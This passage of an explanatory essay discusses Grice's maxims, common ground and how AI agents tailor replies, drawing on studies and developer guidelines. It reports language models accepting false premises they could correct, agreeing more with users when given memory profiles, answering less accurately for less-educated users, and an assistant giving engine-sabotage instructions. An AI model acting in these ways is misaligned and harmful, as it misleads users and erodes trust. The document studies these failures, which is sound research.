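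Alice seems to have presupposed something that wasn't common ground. Stalnaker argues that she did nothing wrong, because it only has to be common ground just after she speaks, when Bob is deciding how to respond. In outline, it gets there like this:

1. Alice's words make it obvious to both of them that she is treating it as common ground that she has a sister.
2. Both already assume that she knows whether she has a sister and that she is being honest.
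3. Bob therefore comes to believe that she has one.
4. Both can see that he will, so her having a sister is now common ground, and Alice was right to treat it as such.

Accommodation lets speakers be brief. "I have a sister, and I have to pick her up at the airport" would give Bob the same information in more words, and might make him think the main point was that the speaker has a sister.

Speakers can bring up news without inviting discussion by treating it as background knowledge. The linguist Kai von Fintel imagines a daughter who tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. Her father can work out that she is engaged, but he would probably have liked to discuss the engagement, and she has presented it as old news. Stalnaker suggests that she may be doing this to avoid that discussion. She has given her father all the information, so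 if she has been uncooperative, it is because she made it awkward for him to respond.

Sometimes a hearer can't accommodate what a speaker takes for granted. A speaker might say out of the blue, "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too". The hearer already believes that other people are having dinner in New York, since millions of them do. But he doesn't know which particular person "too" refers back to, and being willing to accept the speaker's assumption won't tell him. The speaker has left out information the hearer needs, although each word is clear.

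### What to say and what to leave out

Speakers usually leave out what everyone takes for granted, so hearers tend to look for a reason when someone states the obvious. Ekaterina Kravtchenko and Vera Demberg studied this in 2022 with short stories about routine activities. In one, a man goes shopping, and the narrator remarks that he paid the cashier. Readers knew that shoppers pay, so the remark seemed uninformative. To make sense of it, many inferred that he did not usually pay. The inference was stronger when something such as an exclamation mark suggested that the narrator had mentioned the payment deliberately.

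One can see how this might work with some invented numbers. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the man always pays, and allows a 5% chance that he usually doesn't. She thinks the narrator would mention the payment 2% of the time if he always pays, and 40% of the time if he usually doesn't. After the remark, the probability that he usually doesn't pay is:

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.039, or about 51%.

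A true and apparently harmless remark has raised the probability of a suspicion about the man's habits from 5% to about 50%. If the narrator mentioned payments 40% of the time regardless of his habits, the probability would stay at 5%. Stating the obvious is therefore riskier for a speaker who seldom does it.

Common ground also supplies the unstated links that make remarks relevant. Suppose someone asks whether Anna is in the office and a colleague replies, "Her bike's outside." The reply is helpful if both know that Anna cycles to work. If only the colleague knows, the asker may accommodate by concluding that she must. But if both know that Anna leaves her bike there for weeks at a time, the reply hardly answers the question.

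Whether a wording is obscure depends on what the speaker can expect the hearer to recognise. In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark asked pairs of people to put postcards of New York landmarks in the same order by talking about them. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. People who knew the city tended to use names, such as "the Citicorp Building", with partners who also knew it, and to describe the building's appearance to partners who didn't. Partners usually worked out how much the other knew within the first few cards, mostly without asking. Those who didn't know the city also learned names as they went along, so a name that was obscure to them at the start could be the clearest wording by the end.

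People sometimes misjudge what others already know. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 online chats in which people asked for help with Ubuntu, an operating system. One helper assumed that the asker knew how to use "cd", a command for moving between folders, but several messages later the asker wanted to know what to type. Another helper suggested that the asker "try" a command. The asker typed "try" as part of it and got an error because no such command existed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to explain the misunderstanding over "try", it missed the cause.

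About 61% of the chats contained a misunderstanding of this general kind, including 53% of those where the problem was solved and 64% of those that made no progress. Each of those two groups had only about 60 chats, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The annotators also often disagreed about where the misunderstandings were, perhaps because what someone took for granted may only become apparent when a person expresses confusion ten lines later.

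### Letting a false assumption pass

Common ground can contain falsehoods. At a party, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because he knows whom she means. In Stalnaker's terms, it is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it. The falsehood does no harm, because Alice mentioned the drink only to pick out the man.

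In another of his examples, Bob is holding his baby daughter and Alice asks, "How old is he?" Bob can correct her in passing by answering, "She's ten months old." If he just says "Ten months", he says nothing false, but Alice has some reason to take his silence as agreement. That answer breaks neither of Grice's specific maxims of Quality, but it may break Quantity, depending on why she asked. If Alice is making small talk, Bob can let the mistake pass, but if she is a nurse filling in a form, he should correct it.

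*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tests how three language models respond when a false assumption matters, using loaded questions about German politics. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right party, did not favour permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD did favour them, according to the position it had supplied to an official voting-advice website. Seven annotators judged whether each answer accepted the false assumption, rejected it or left the matter unclear. They also counted an answer as a rejection if the model admitted that it didn't know.

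| Model | Accepted the false assumption | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

The models' failure to reject false assumptions is only partly due to ignorance. The models were also asked directly about the parties' positions, six times for each position. Even where GPT-4o got all six answers right, it rejected the corresponding false assumption on all three attempts only 53% of the time. So it often accepted a false assumption, or at least failed to challenge it, despite having the information it needed.

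Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to tact, since people often avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly 89.5% of the time when the right answer was "yes", but only 63.6% of the time when it was "no". But a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same figures without anything resembling concern for the user's feelings.

People miss false assumptions too. In a well-known demonstration, psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many people answer "two" although they know it was Noah. The study of loaded questions had no human comparison, and all three models date from 2024, so we can't tell from it how a current agent would compare with a well-informed person. But someone who asks a political question to learn something has more at stake than Alice did with the martini. If an agent explains why the voters were angry,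 the user will reasonably conclude that the agent shares the assumption, and may become surer of it.

### Checking that a message got through

Models also seem to do less grounding than people. Lachenmaier and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues found dialogue generated by language models to be 77.5% less likely than human conversation to contain grounding acts, such as clarifications and follow-up questions. This alone doesn't show that anyone misunderstood anything. People can scroll back through a chat, which may make some of the checking unnecessary.

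A puzzle gives better evidence, because the researchers can see whether the partners understood each other. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people each solved a series of puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by exchanging messages. One partner, the Helper, could see a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had to find those pieces among 24, many of which looked similar, and put them in the right places. The person was the Helper in half of the pairs and the Worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the Helper could also see what the Worker had placed so far.

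As expected, pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. In earlier experiments on pairs of people, those without a shared view made up for it by talking and checking more, but in this study, pairs without one clarified and corrected less. In one exchange, a person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then gave the next instruction instead of asking what the piece looked like.

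GPT-4.1 also kept using descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after both partners knew which piece it was. People working together usually shorten such descriptions as they build common ground, and the human Helpers in this study tended to do so, using phrases such as "the checkerboard". A description that was the right length on first mention had become too long by Grice's maxim of brevity.

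In a follow-up, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested newer models on instructions recorded in these puzzles. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. Making an instruction vaguer raised the models' reported uncertainty about which piece it meant. But adding pieces that resembled the right one, while keeping the instruction the same, raised errors from 19% to 50% and hardly changed the reported uncertainty. "The pink spiral" is clear if there is one pink spiral but ambiguous if there are two. The models' reported uncertainty seemed to depend more on an instruction's wording than on the pieces available.

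Poelitz and colleagues then asked 210 people to read recorded exchanges from the Helper's point of view and decide whether to accept each placement or step in. Different groups saw different versions of the model's message.

| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
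| The same, with doubts added to about half the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubts added when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people could not tell correct placements from wrong ones at all. The model often just repeated the Helper's description, which sounds like confirmation but gives the Helper nothing to check. Describing the piece actually chosen made the message longer and much more useful. Adding doubts to the description helped further when the researchers, who knew the right answers, decided where to put them, but no working agent could do that. Doubts based on the model's own uncertainty did worse than the plain description on correct placements and helped little on wrong ones. The participants were judging someone else's recorded conversation and couldn't ask the model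 anything.

### Giving instructions from private information

In these puzzles, each partner has information that the other lacks. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) based a formal account of the maxims on such a situation in *Flout at Your Own Risk*. In their task, three Directors each see one side of a structure of large Lego blocks and tell a Builder how to copy it. Everyone can see the Builder's board, but each Director's view of the target is private. A Director therefore has to convey what is in her view and not yet on the board.

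Let *d* be the set of facts in a Director's private view, *w* the facts already true of the board, and *u* the facts that her instruction conveys. VanderHoeven and colleagues call an instruction fully actionable if it meets two conditions:

1. Everything in *u* is also in *d*, and at least one thing in *u* is not in *w*. The instruction is true to her view and adds something new.
2. |*u* ∩ *d*| / |*u* ∪ (*d* \ *w*)| = 1, where the bars mean the number of facts in a set and *d* \ *w* means the facts in her view that the board doesn't yet match.

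Suppose a red block is already in place, and a blue one and a green one are missing. If the Director correctly says where both missing blocks go, the fraction is 2/2. If she mentions only the blue one, it is 1/2. If she mentions only the blue one and her words also fit a second, wrong position, *u* contains one true fact and one false one, and the fraction falls to 1/3.

VanderHoeven and colleagues prove that an instruction is fully actionable only if it satisfies all four kinds of maxim. They associate Quality and Relation with the first condition, and Quantity and Manner with the second. They therefore predict that false or irrelevant instructions will lead to failed moves, while incomplete or unclear ones will lead to possible but wrong moves. They also predict that a more capable listener can make up for an unclear instruction but not for a false one.

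The proof is short because the maxims are defined in the same terms as the conditions, but these definitions differ slightly from Grice's. The Builder can place only one block per turn, so a Director who mentions only the blue block may have told him exactly what he needs, yet she scores 1/2. Grice's good helper hands over the screws needed at that stage of the repair, not all the screws in the car. A Director who names both missing blocks and the red one that everyone can see scores 3/3, so the formula doesn't penalise stating the obvious. That makes sense when she is using the red block as a landmark, but it doesn't account for the kind of redundancy that made readers suspicious about the man who paid the cashier.

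The predicted division between maxims isn't very sharp either. An ambiguous instruction, as defined here, conveys something false on one of its readings, so it fails the first condition too. The argument has to rely more on the experiments than on the theorem.

VanderHoeven and colleagues ran the task with small OpenAI models for 20 turns per game, first without any private information. When a single agent saw all three views and did the building, it completed about 92% of the structure with GPT-4.1-mini and 93% with GPT-5.4-mini. When Directors had to instruct a Builder, and every agent could still see all three views, completion was 40% and 46%.

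These percentages include what was already complete at the start, about 30% of the board on average, so the single agent added 62 to 64 percentage points and the groups added only 10 to 16. But the single agent also received three legal moves at each step, chosen using the real target, while the groups had a weaker aid, a tool that estimated the effect of each Director's instruction. Some of the gap must come from this difference in help rather than from the difficulty of communicating, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

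Groups did worse still when the views were kept private. With GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, they gained 5.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini Directors and 7.9 with GPT-5.4-mini Directors. Without the tool, they gained 1.4 and 5.4. Prompting the Builder to consider how well each instruction met the maxims raised the 5.8-point gain to 8.7, a barely significant increase, but made no clear difference with the GPT-5.4-mini Directors. The lack of a clear difference fits the rational speech act model, since a listener has less to work out when the speaker has already chosen her words with him in mind.

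The failures broadly followed the predictions. Moves succeeded more often when Directors described colour, size and position accurately. Directors sometimes kept giving instructions after their own side was finished, and following these often led to a failed move. GPT-4.1-mini failed more often on longer messages from one of the weaker Directors, but GPT-5.4-mini did better on them. Putting two instructions in one message made almost no difference to either Builder. But length is a crude measure of saying too much, since an accurate description of a block's position may need more words.

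All the speakers and listeners in these games were models, and VanderHoeven and colleagues make no specific claims about how models cooperate with people. The agents also shared a fixed goal that a program could score. People who ask an agent for advice often have only a rough idea of what they want, and may not mention the facts that matter most. The game also doesn't test what a listener infers beyond the instruction. An agent could place every block correctly and still not know that "some of the tests failed" suggests that others passed.

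People can also work with instructions that would score poorly under the formula. In a recording of people doing the same kind of task, a Director says only "The long." The Builder can't tell which colours are meant, so he asks whether one of the blocks is green. A different Director tells him that the bottom one is, and he removes a block to reach it. Strictly speaking, the first Director said too little, but the Builder needed only a brief question to get the missing information.

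## Ways of building the maxims into an agent

A conversational agent often knows little about a request beyond its words. Suppose someone asks it, "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" The person asking could be a school pupil or a statistician, and the agent may not know which.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is really no effect. A fair coin tossed five times will land heads every time in about 3% of attempts (1 in 32), so data with a p-value of 0.03 are about as surprising as five heads in a row. Many people wrongly think a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the result is a fluke. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a bound in 2001 that shows how far off this can be. If "no effect" and "some effect" seemed equally likely beforehand, then under fairly general assumptions the probability of "no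 effect" after a result with that p-value is still at least 22%.

| Head | School pupil | Statistician | Unknown person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One idea and an example | More than the definition, which she knows | The definition, and perhaps a warning about the usual mistake |
| Quality | A simplification that is still true | An exact statement, with its assumptions | A simplification that is still true |
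| Relation | Probably what the term means | Perhaps how strong the evidence is, or how to explain it to a client | Hard to tell |
| Manner | Everyday words | Technical terms, which save her time | Everyday words, with technical terms explained |

Developers can't write a separate reply for everyone who might send the same message. They can give the agent general principles, train it on people's judgements of replies, or give it more information about the sender.

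### Programs with a fixed purpose

Researchers were building Grice's maxims into software long before today's language models. In *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, Krause and Vossen (2024) found 78 relevant papers published between 1990 and 2024. Many early programs did one narrow task, such as describing an object so that a hearer could pick it out.

Grice's rule against saying too much seems to call for the shortest description that fits only the right object. Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter compared several ways of programming the maxims in 1995, and concluded that the simplest and fastest often comes closest to how people talk. Their program checks properties in a fixed order, such as colour and then size. It includes a property if this rules out at least one wrong object, and stops when only the right one is left. To distinguish a large red cup from a small red cup and a small blue one, it first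 uses "red" to rule out the blue cup, then "large" to rule out the small red one. It produces "the large red cup", although "the large cup" would have been enough. People often add unnecessary words like this too.

The program can decide what to include because its purpose never changes and it has a list of every object the hearer might confuse with the right one. Another program in the survey, which Michael Young described in 1999, decided which parts of a plan to mention by using a model of how the hearer reasons about plans. An agent that answers questions from the public has no such list or model to start from when it receives the p-value question.

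### Written principles

Developers can also state the maxims in ordinary language and train or instruct a model to follow them. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) adapts Grice's four categories and adds two, benevolence and transparency.

| Maxim | What a reply should do |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Give enough information, without unnecessary detail |
| Quality | Be factual and supported by evidence where possible, and reflect what the speaker knows |
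| Relevance | Address what the other person said, directly and helpfully, and stay on topic |
| Manner | Be clear and organised, in language suited to the recipient's level of understanding |
| Benevolence | Avoid rudeness and harm, and don't go along with harmful requests |
| Transparency | Be open about the limits of what the speaker knows, can do or is willing to discuss |

These maxims are more specific than Grice's. An agent that tells the statistician about five heads in a row breaks the second requirement of Quantity, and one that gives the pupil a formula breaks the second requirement of Manner. Miehling and colleagues also take Relevance to imply that speakers should ask when they are unsure what the other person means. In one example, a user asks what it costs to own a home and then writes, "Oh sorry, I meant tax". They recommend that the agent ask whether the user means the tax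 on buying a home or the yearly property tax.

Miehling and colleagues tested whether three open models could recognise violations of the maxims in 1,000 excerpts from conversations between people and an AI assistant. They did not test whether models follow the maxims, because they thought that what makes a good reply varies so much between contexts that the results would be too noisy. Each model judged each excerpt five times against 12 requirements, which excluded the one about reflecting what the speaker knows. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the excerpts by hand for comparison.

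One requirement often affected the models' labels for another. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to "mess with the engine" of a car, and the assistant tells them. The reply is harmful but on topic. Llama 3 70B labeled it off topic, with the explanation that an assistant should not give instructions for damaging an engine. Miehling and colleagues attribute this to training that had made the models moralistic even about requirements unrelated to harm.

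The same model was least accurate at judging whether the language suited the recipient, the judgment that matters most for the p-value question. But the two researchers who supplied the correct answers did not know the recipients either, so some of the model's errors may be reasonable disagreements. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might confuse the requirements less.

Developers' own principles are longer and explain in more detail how to interpret a request. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while one who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

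Anthropic also tells Claude to consider the person's final goals and "background desiderata", which are standards the person might not think to mention. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out others that it notices, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work. It should also keep to the same programming language without being told to. A pupil with homework on p-values presumably wants to understand them well enough to answer the next question, and would not think to ask for an explanation without calculus.

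By default, Claude treats messages from unknown users as if they came from a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Anthropic wrote this mainly to settle how far Claude should trust people, but it also suggests a level of explanation for the p-value question. An ordinary adult would probably want the plain definition and perhaps the coin example. Claude should also avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age, so sounding like homework may not be enough reason to treat a question as coming from a child.

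The constitution's honesty rules cover misleading people with true statements, such as the teacher's report that "some" students passed when all of them did. An agent could similarly mislead the pupil by replying that a p-value of 0.03 is "statistically significant". This is true by the usual standard of 0.05, but a pupil, unlike a statistician, may well take "significant" to mean "important".

In Anthropic's example of withholding information openly, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss the weather, probably so that customers don't treat Claude's remarks as a forecast of delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say that it can't discuss it, which Grice calls opting out. The customer then knows that she hasn't had an answer, unlike the customer who asked about a refund and heard only that many people prefer store credit.

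For the most part, Anthropic prefers cultivating Claude's judgement to giving it strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation. A rule that explanations must include an example would help the pupil but waste the statistician's time. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. If Claude gives the statistician the coin example, it has misjudged what she wanted, but nobody can point to a rule it broke.

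OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also leaves these decisions to judgement. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, lists defaults that include asking clarifying questions "when necessary" and being "thorough but efficient". Thoroughness and efficiency conflict here, and the balance depends on who is asking. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that some of its defaults would not suit all users and contexts. It also warned that an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files.

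The 2025 versions of the Model Spec treat it as a kind of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This would cover the teacher's "some" too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an August update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem Lachenmaier and colleagues studied with their loaded questions about German politics.

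Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) used models as judges to test 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. Compliance is easier to judge for some statements than for others. A judge can check whether a reply contains an insult without knowing who received it, but needs to know something about the recipient to check whether the reply was "thorough but efficient".

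### Preference training

In preference training, raters compare replies without having to define "enough" information or say what makes one reply better. This is useful because people can often recognise a good explanation more easily than they can describe one. But the raters usually didn't ask the question and don't know who did, so they may misjudge how much that person needs to be told.

Developers often use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

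P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose raters compare a plain and a technical answer to the p-value question. Three-quarters imagine an ordinary reader and choose the plain answer, while the rest imagine a specialist and choose the technical one. The reward model fits these choices by scoring the plain answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Each answer gets the same score whoever asks the question, so training the agent to score higher makes it more likely to give the plain answer even to the statistician.

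In a 2023 paper, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues called this problem "hidden context". They proved that standard preference learning in effect ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The votes don't record how much each choice matters. If most raters slightly prefer a reply that says there is a 3% chance of a fluke, because that claim is simple, their votes can outweigh those of a few who know it is false.

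Raters also tend to favour longer replies. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from models writing more. Rewarding models for length alone reproduced most of the gains over the original models, as measured by simulated preferences.

Automated raters can also favor longer replies. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues examined AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares replies with those of a standard opponent. They used a version of GPT-4 as both the opponent and the model under test, so its expected score was 50%. Telling the tested model to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and telling it to be verbose raised the score to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

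Such a correction can stop developers from mistaking length for quality, but it doesn't show who needs a longer reply. The pupil may need 80 words to understand a p-value, while the statistician may need ten, or a page if she wants to know how the bound works. An agent whose replies are the right length on average could still tell both of them too much or too little.

Raters who judge one reply at a time may also discourage an agent from asking questions or admitting ignorance. Miehling and colleagues report that during the training of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, raters often marked it down for answering "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, although it is unclear what truthful answer they expected. Michael Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models seldom ask clarifying questions because raters don't see how the conversation would continue. They had replies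 judged partly on simulated later turns, then used these judgements to train models to ask questions. The trained models' answers matched what different users had meant about 5% better.

Raters can judge a reply more fairly if they know what the asker wants. In a study first released in 2024, Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues generated follow-up questions that would clarify a request, along with possible answers, and gave these to the people and models comparing the replies. One of their example requests is "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", where a good answer depends on the asker's expertise. For the p-value question, this might mean telling raters that the asker is 14 and has not studied probability.

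With this context, evaluators relied less on superficial features such as style and sometimes reversed their verdict on which of two models was better. The models differed in how well they adapted when given the context. Without context, their replies seemed to suit people in rich Western countries best, which suggests that a reply meant for nobody in particular may still suit some people better than others.

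This method makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers had to invent the contexts. Even if all the raters agreed on the best reply for a 14-year-old and the best reply for a statistician, a developer would still need to know how many people of each kind use the agent. The agent could use what it learned from those ratings only if it could tell who had sent the message.

### Supplying context or asking for it

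The company that deploys an agent often knows something about its users. A school that puts the agent into a homework app can state in the system prompt that most users are between 12 and 14. The p-value question then probably calls for the coin explanation. The maker of a statistics package could describe its users as researchers, and the agent could skip the definition. But a system prompt describes typical users, so a teacher who tries the homework app may get a reply meant for her pupils.

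A user may not know what is in an agent's prompt, and Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may be unable to see it. Suppose the prompt includes a pupil's year group, which she has never mentioned. An agent that wrote "As you're in Year 8" might confuse or alarm her. It can use the information to choose simpler words without treating it as common ground.

An agent can use its memory of earlier conversations as context about a user. If she has spent the past month asking about regression models, she probably doesn't need the coin example. But people's purposes change, and today she might be helping her daughter with homework. An agent that relies on what it remembers would then give her the wrong reply, with more confidence than if it knew nothing about her.

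Information about a user can also change parts of a reply that should stay the same. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave three models factual questions along with short descriptions of the people asking. The models were less accurate and less truthful for people described as having less education or weaker English. A pupil needs a simpler answer than a statistician, but the maxim of Quality requires as much care about accuracy for the pupil, and perhaps more, since the pupil is less likely to notice a mistake.

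Shomik Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory in 2025, using two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people. Models were often more likely to agree with users when given this context, especially as a profile of the user drawn from those conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, the researchers report a 45% increase. An agent with a record of a researcher's belief that her p-value proves her theory may therefore be less likely to correct her.

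Models also infer things that users haven't told them. *Presumed Cultural Identity*, a 2025 study by Siddhesh Pawar and colleagues, found that models asked for suggestions made strong assumptions about users' cultural background from their names alone. These assumptions may often be right, but a user whose surname misleads the agent can't easily see why it recommended one restaurant over another.

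An agent can avoid some wrong guesses by asking. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely each kind of user is and how harmful a poor reply would be. The table gives invented values for four ways of responding to the p-value question, where *c* is the inconvenience to the user of having to answer a question first.

| Response | Value to a pupil | Value to a statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 10 | 4 |
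| Technical explanation | 1 | 10 |
| Plain sentence, then technical detail | 8 | 8 |
| Ask first, then give the right explanation | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

If *p* is the probability that the user is a pupil, the plain explanation is worth 4 + 6*p* on average and the technical one 10 − 9*p*. If the agent can't ask, it should give the plain explanation when *p* is above 2/3, the technical one when *p* is below 2/9, and the combined reply in between. A pupil can stop reading the combined reply after its first sentence, and a statistician can skip that sentence. If the agent can ask and *c* is 1, asking is best whenever *p* is between 1/9 and 5/6. If *c* is more than 2, asking is never best, because the combined reply is always worth more.

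The request to clean up a desktop is different, because no single response would suit both a user who wants the files arranged and one who wants them deleted. Deleting the wrong files could also do far more harm than a short delay, so the agent should ask which the user wants.

Jie Zou and colleagues found in a 2023 study of web search that high-quality clarifying questions improved people's performance and satisfaction. Questions of low or middling quality did harm, and people might have done better with none. "Could you give me more context?" would probably be a poor reply to the p-value question, because it leaves the user to work out what the agent needs to know. "Is this for a class, or are you interpreting a study?" is easier to answer.

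In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues introduced CollabLLM, which trains models to choose replies by their likely effect on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The trained model could also offer suggestions, so the benefit did not come from clarifying questions alone. Still, the shorter times suggest that a longer exchange at the start need not slow people down overall.

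### Scoring replies against the maxims

Developers need to measure replies to find out whether any of these methods works. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit forums, which they assigned to seven countries. They had three open models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3) reply to each post. Llama 3.1 then judged whether each reply met or violated each of Grice's four maxims.

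The replies mostly satisfied the maxim of Quality but tended to be too wordy. Pawar and colleagues compared the models on the three most common topics for each country, for a total of 21 comparisons. Gemma did best on Quantity in 19 and tied with the others in two.

This consistency may mean that Gemma was better at working out how much each person wanted to know, or that it had a general style that the judge scored highly. The judge's labels can't distinguish between these explanations, because it received only the post and the reply. Some people explain their situation in a post, and the judge could take this into account. But if someone had posted only "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?", the judge would have had to give the coin explanation the same score whether a pupil or a statistician had asked.

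Some of the judge's instructions also differ from Grice's maxims. A reply met the maxim of Quality if it provided explanations, and violated it if it contained guesswork or unexplained facts. Pawar and colleagues say clearly that they did not assess factual accuracy. By this standard, a well-explained account of the 3% chance of a fluke could pass, while a correct one-line definition for the statistician could fail.

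Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 of Llama's replies. The table shows how often each of them thought the label was correct.

| Maxim | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

The judge did worst on Relation, where the first annotator rejected nearly half of its labels. Quality may have been easier because a reader can see whether a reply contains an explanation without knowing anything about the asker. The annotators saw the judge's label before giving their own, which could have made them more likely to agree. They also didn't know the people who wrote the posts, so even full agreement would show only that the judge's labels fit the annotators' idea of a typical asker.

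Pawar and colleagues report violations by country, but warn against concluding from the differences that models communicate worse with some countries than with others. The forums attracted different questions, and the maxims themselves may reflect Western habits. A judge could mark a reply as too long or too indirect when people in the community concerned would find it normal. The same judge would presumably fail the Malagasy man who said his mother was either in the house or at the market, although his neighbours might have expected nothing more. The researchers therefore rely only on comparisons between models within a country.

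An automated judge can still detect some failures without knowing who asked the question. A reply that never explains what a p-value is would probably be too little for a pupil or an ordinary adult, and a reply that repeats the same sentence three times is too much for anyone. To detect other failures, the judge needs a description of the asker, such as those Malaviya and colleagues supplied, or evidence of what happened after the reply. For example, researchers could show the reply to some pupils and ask them whether a p-value of 0.03 means that there is a 3% chance of a fluke. If most of them still said yes, the reply was not informative enough for them. This would be too slow for hundreds of thousands of replies, but developers could check the judge against results from a few hundred, which would be better than checking it against another model's opinion.

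## The argument that maxims alone cannot guide an agent

A developer who tests replies on school pupils has already decided that the replies are for pupils. Grice's maxims can't make that decision, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude from gaps of this kind that an agent needs more than the maxims. They argue for this in a few sentences, which come to roughly the following:

1. The maxims have some validity in every domain of conversation, so there is a good initial case for building agents that follow them.
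2. What it takes to satisfy a maxim varies with the implied meanings of words, speakers' expectations and assumptions about background knowledge.
3. To follow the maxims, an agent must therefore know what they require in the exchange at hand.
4. The maxims do not supply that knowledge.
5. So the maxims are not enough, and agents also need ideals specific to each domain.

If steps 3 and 4 are right, the maxims alone are not enough to guide an agent. Whether ideals for each domain would fill the gap depends on what those ideals are.

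### Ideals for three domains

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these norms discursive ideals, and derive them from what people in a domain are jointly trying to do.

| Domain | Shared aim | Ideals | Effect on the maxim of Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | To explain, predict and control things | Fit with the evidence, simplicity, consistency, accurate prediction | Strict, but looser for untested ideas in informal talk |
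| Democratic debate | To manage differences and cooperate despite them | Civility, sincerity, willingness to give reasons | Sincerity counts as well as accuracy |
| Creative exchange | To produce original work and express oneself | Originality, creative freedom | Mostly lapses inside the story |

The ideals within a domain can conflict. A scientist who fits a straight line to data gets a relationship that is easy to grasp, but a more complicated curve may match the data better. Scientists also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this with the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of declaring a chemical toxic.

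A little decision theory makes the point more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the chemical is toxic, *F* the cost of treating a safe chemical as toxic, and *M* the cost of treating a toxic one as safe. Treating it as toxic has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or in other words when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If wrongly calling a chemical toxic is as bad as missing a toxic one, the threshold for calling it toxic is a probability of 1/2. If missing a toxic chemical is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/10. The manufacturer and the people living next to the factory may disagree about how bad each mistake is, and therefore about whether the evidence is enough to call the chemical toxic. An agent could avoid part of the problem by giving the probability and leaving the decision to the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it should also be able to explain the value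 judgements behind a scientific claim.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put civility first in democratic debate. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it on Twitter in 2016 because it was producing obscene and inflammatory messages. Theories of democracy disagree about how much civility to demand, but they agree in ruling out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to wreck the discussion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie civility to real respect for others rather than to local custom, since some societies have expected people of low status to demean themselves. They add that because agents are not citizens, they have no right to free speech and nobody has to tolerate their supposed opinions.

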